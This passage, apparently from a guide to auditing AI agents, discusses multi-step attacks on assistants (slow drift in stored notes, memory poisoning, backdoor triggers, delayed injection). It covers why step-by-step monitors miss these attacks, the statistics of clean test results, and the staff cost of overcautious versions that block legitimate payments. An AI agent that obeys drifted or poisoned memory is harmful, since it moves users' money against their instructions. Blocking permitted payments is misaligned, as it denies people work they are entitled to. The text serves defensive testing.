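In some attacks, no single step looks wrong. A note might change from "supplier A was cheapest in May" to "supplier A is usually cheapest", and later to "no need to compare prices before ordering from supplier A". Each version is close to the one before it, so a check that compares only consecutive versions may pass them all. Comparing the last version with the first, and with the buyer's original instruction, would reveal the change.

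A University of Regina researcher, writing in Stuff, describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that followed 2,614 simulated attacks over many steps. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers or slow drift. Checks of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until the effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect, so an auditor shouldn't stop a test just because the agent seems to have recovered.

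The article gives no detection rates, but two other experiments do. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied runs in which an agent used only legitimate tools but departed from the user's task. They measured how well different scores separated these runs from harmless ones, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best of 27 single-step scores reached 73.5%. A model that judged whether the agent's role, goal and evidence still matched the user's request over the whole run scored above 97%. Part of this gain probably came from comparing the run with the request, which the single-step scores mostly didn't do.

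Pinjari tested a simple classifier that looks only at surface features of a run. It caught 55.4% of the attacks overall, but only 23.1% of those the agent carried out after a delay.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor makes 100 independent attempts on the payment tool and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be well above zero. The highest rate that is consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce 100 failures in a row 5% of the time:

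(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

For n failures and no successes, 3/n is a good approximation. The same reasoning shows how easily a short test can miss a real weakness:

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest rate still consistent with the result | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

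An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

These formulas apply only if attempts are independent, but an adaptive attacker learns from failures. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 90%, compared with 18% if the rate had stayed at 1%. The attacker can also reuse a successful text against other companies with similar assistants.

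Repeated tests are often not independent either. If an auditor runs ten attack texts ten times each, they learn a lot about those ten texts but much less about any other. Under the approximation for correlated reports, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same text, the 100 runs are equivalent to only about 18 independent ones. The highest rate consistent with the results then rises from 3% to about 15%. Even this estimate assumes that the ten texts are a fair sample of what an attacker would write, which nobody can guarantee.

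An audit report should therefore state how many different attacks the auditor tried, how many attempts each attacker had, and what the attacker knew and could observe. Readers can't interpret a success rate without this information.

### Measuring the cost alongside

An assistant that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero. The auditor therefore has to run legitimate tasks through the same system with the same settings, and measure what the protection costs. Suppose the company compares two versions of its assistant over a month with 400 legitimate payments:

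| Measure | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks in 300 attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 60 | 8 |
| Approvals requested | 380 | 45 |
| Correct lone warnings ignored, out of 20 | 14 | 3 |
| Cost of running the models | $120 | $310 |

If releasing a blocked payment takes five minutes and reading an approval takes one, version A uses about 11 hours of staff time and version B about an hour and a half. At $40 an hour, the total cost is about $573 for A and $367 for B, even though B's models cost more to run. Version A's 380 requests also make approval fatigue more likely. The company can measure this fatigue by mixing in a few false requests, with safeguards that prevent any actual payment, and counting how many the accountant catches.

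The lone warnings test whether the assistant has become too sceptical. In each case, several sources agree on something false and one reliable source contradicts them. For example, the supplier might claim in three messages that the paper arrived intact, while the warehouse reports water damage. If the assistant dismisses the warehouse's report, an attack success rate wouldn't count the mistake, because no attacker has moved any money.

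Real defences can differ in the same way. In the CarryoverBench tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the warning in the system prompt stopped all 66 delayed attacks and the marker around stored files stopped all but two, a difference that could easily be chance. But under attack, the model scored 78.6% on its legitimate tasks with the warning and 94.9% with the marker. The exact gap is uncertain because Xu and colleagues had only 12 kinds of legitimate task, but a company comparing only attack rates would have had no reason to prefer the marker.

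The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* uses test data from AgentDojo with 2,294 compromised runs and 392 harmless ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. On that data, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. If only one run in 1,000 contained an attack, about 4% of its alarms would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

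### When to test again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. These changes call for a fresh one:

| Change | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| New tool, or a new description of an old one | New rows and columns in the matrix, and any detector that has never seen the tool |
| New model or model version | Adapted attacks, delayed attacks and legitimate tasks |
| New memory software or agent framework | All three stages of the delayed tests |
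| New user group | Who can affect whose actions and data, and how often the system blocks their normal requests |
| New connection or write permission | Every path that now leads to a protected outcome |
| New policy or type of endorsement | The scripted test of the software checks, and legitimate tasks near the limit |

A new tool can undermine a detector without affecting anything else. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in *AgentDrift*, so most tools in one collection would be new to a detector trained on the other. A new model can change both the false alarm rate and the attack rate. Deshmukh and Das point out in *MemShield* that earlier defences for agent memory offered no limit on false alarms that would still hold after a change of model.

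Changing the software around the model can matter as much. When Xu and colleagues ran their 36 memory attacks in a different agent framework, the attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3-235B and from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new framework's built-in scanner detected none of the attack files, so it did not cause the improvement.

Some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a model or a supplier edits a tool description. The company can watch for these by running a fixed set of a few hundred attacks and legitimate tasks every night. A clean result is little evidence that the system can resist new attacks, but a sudden change in the score for either the attacks or the tasks shows that something in the system is different and that the full tests are due.
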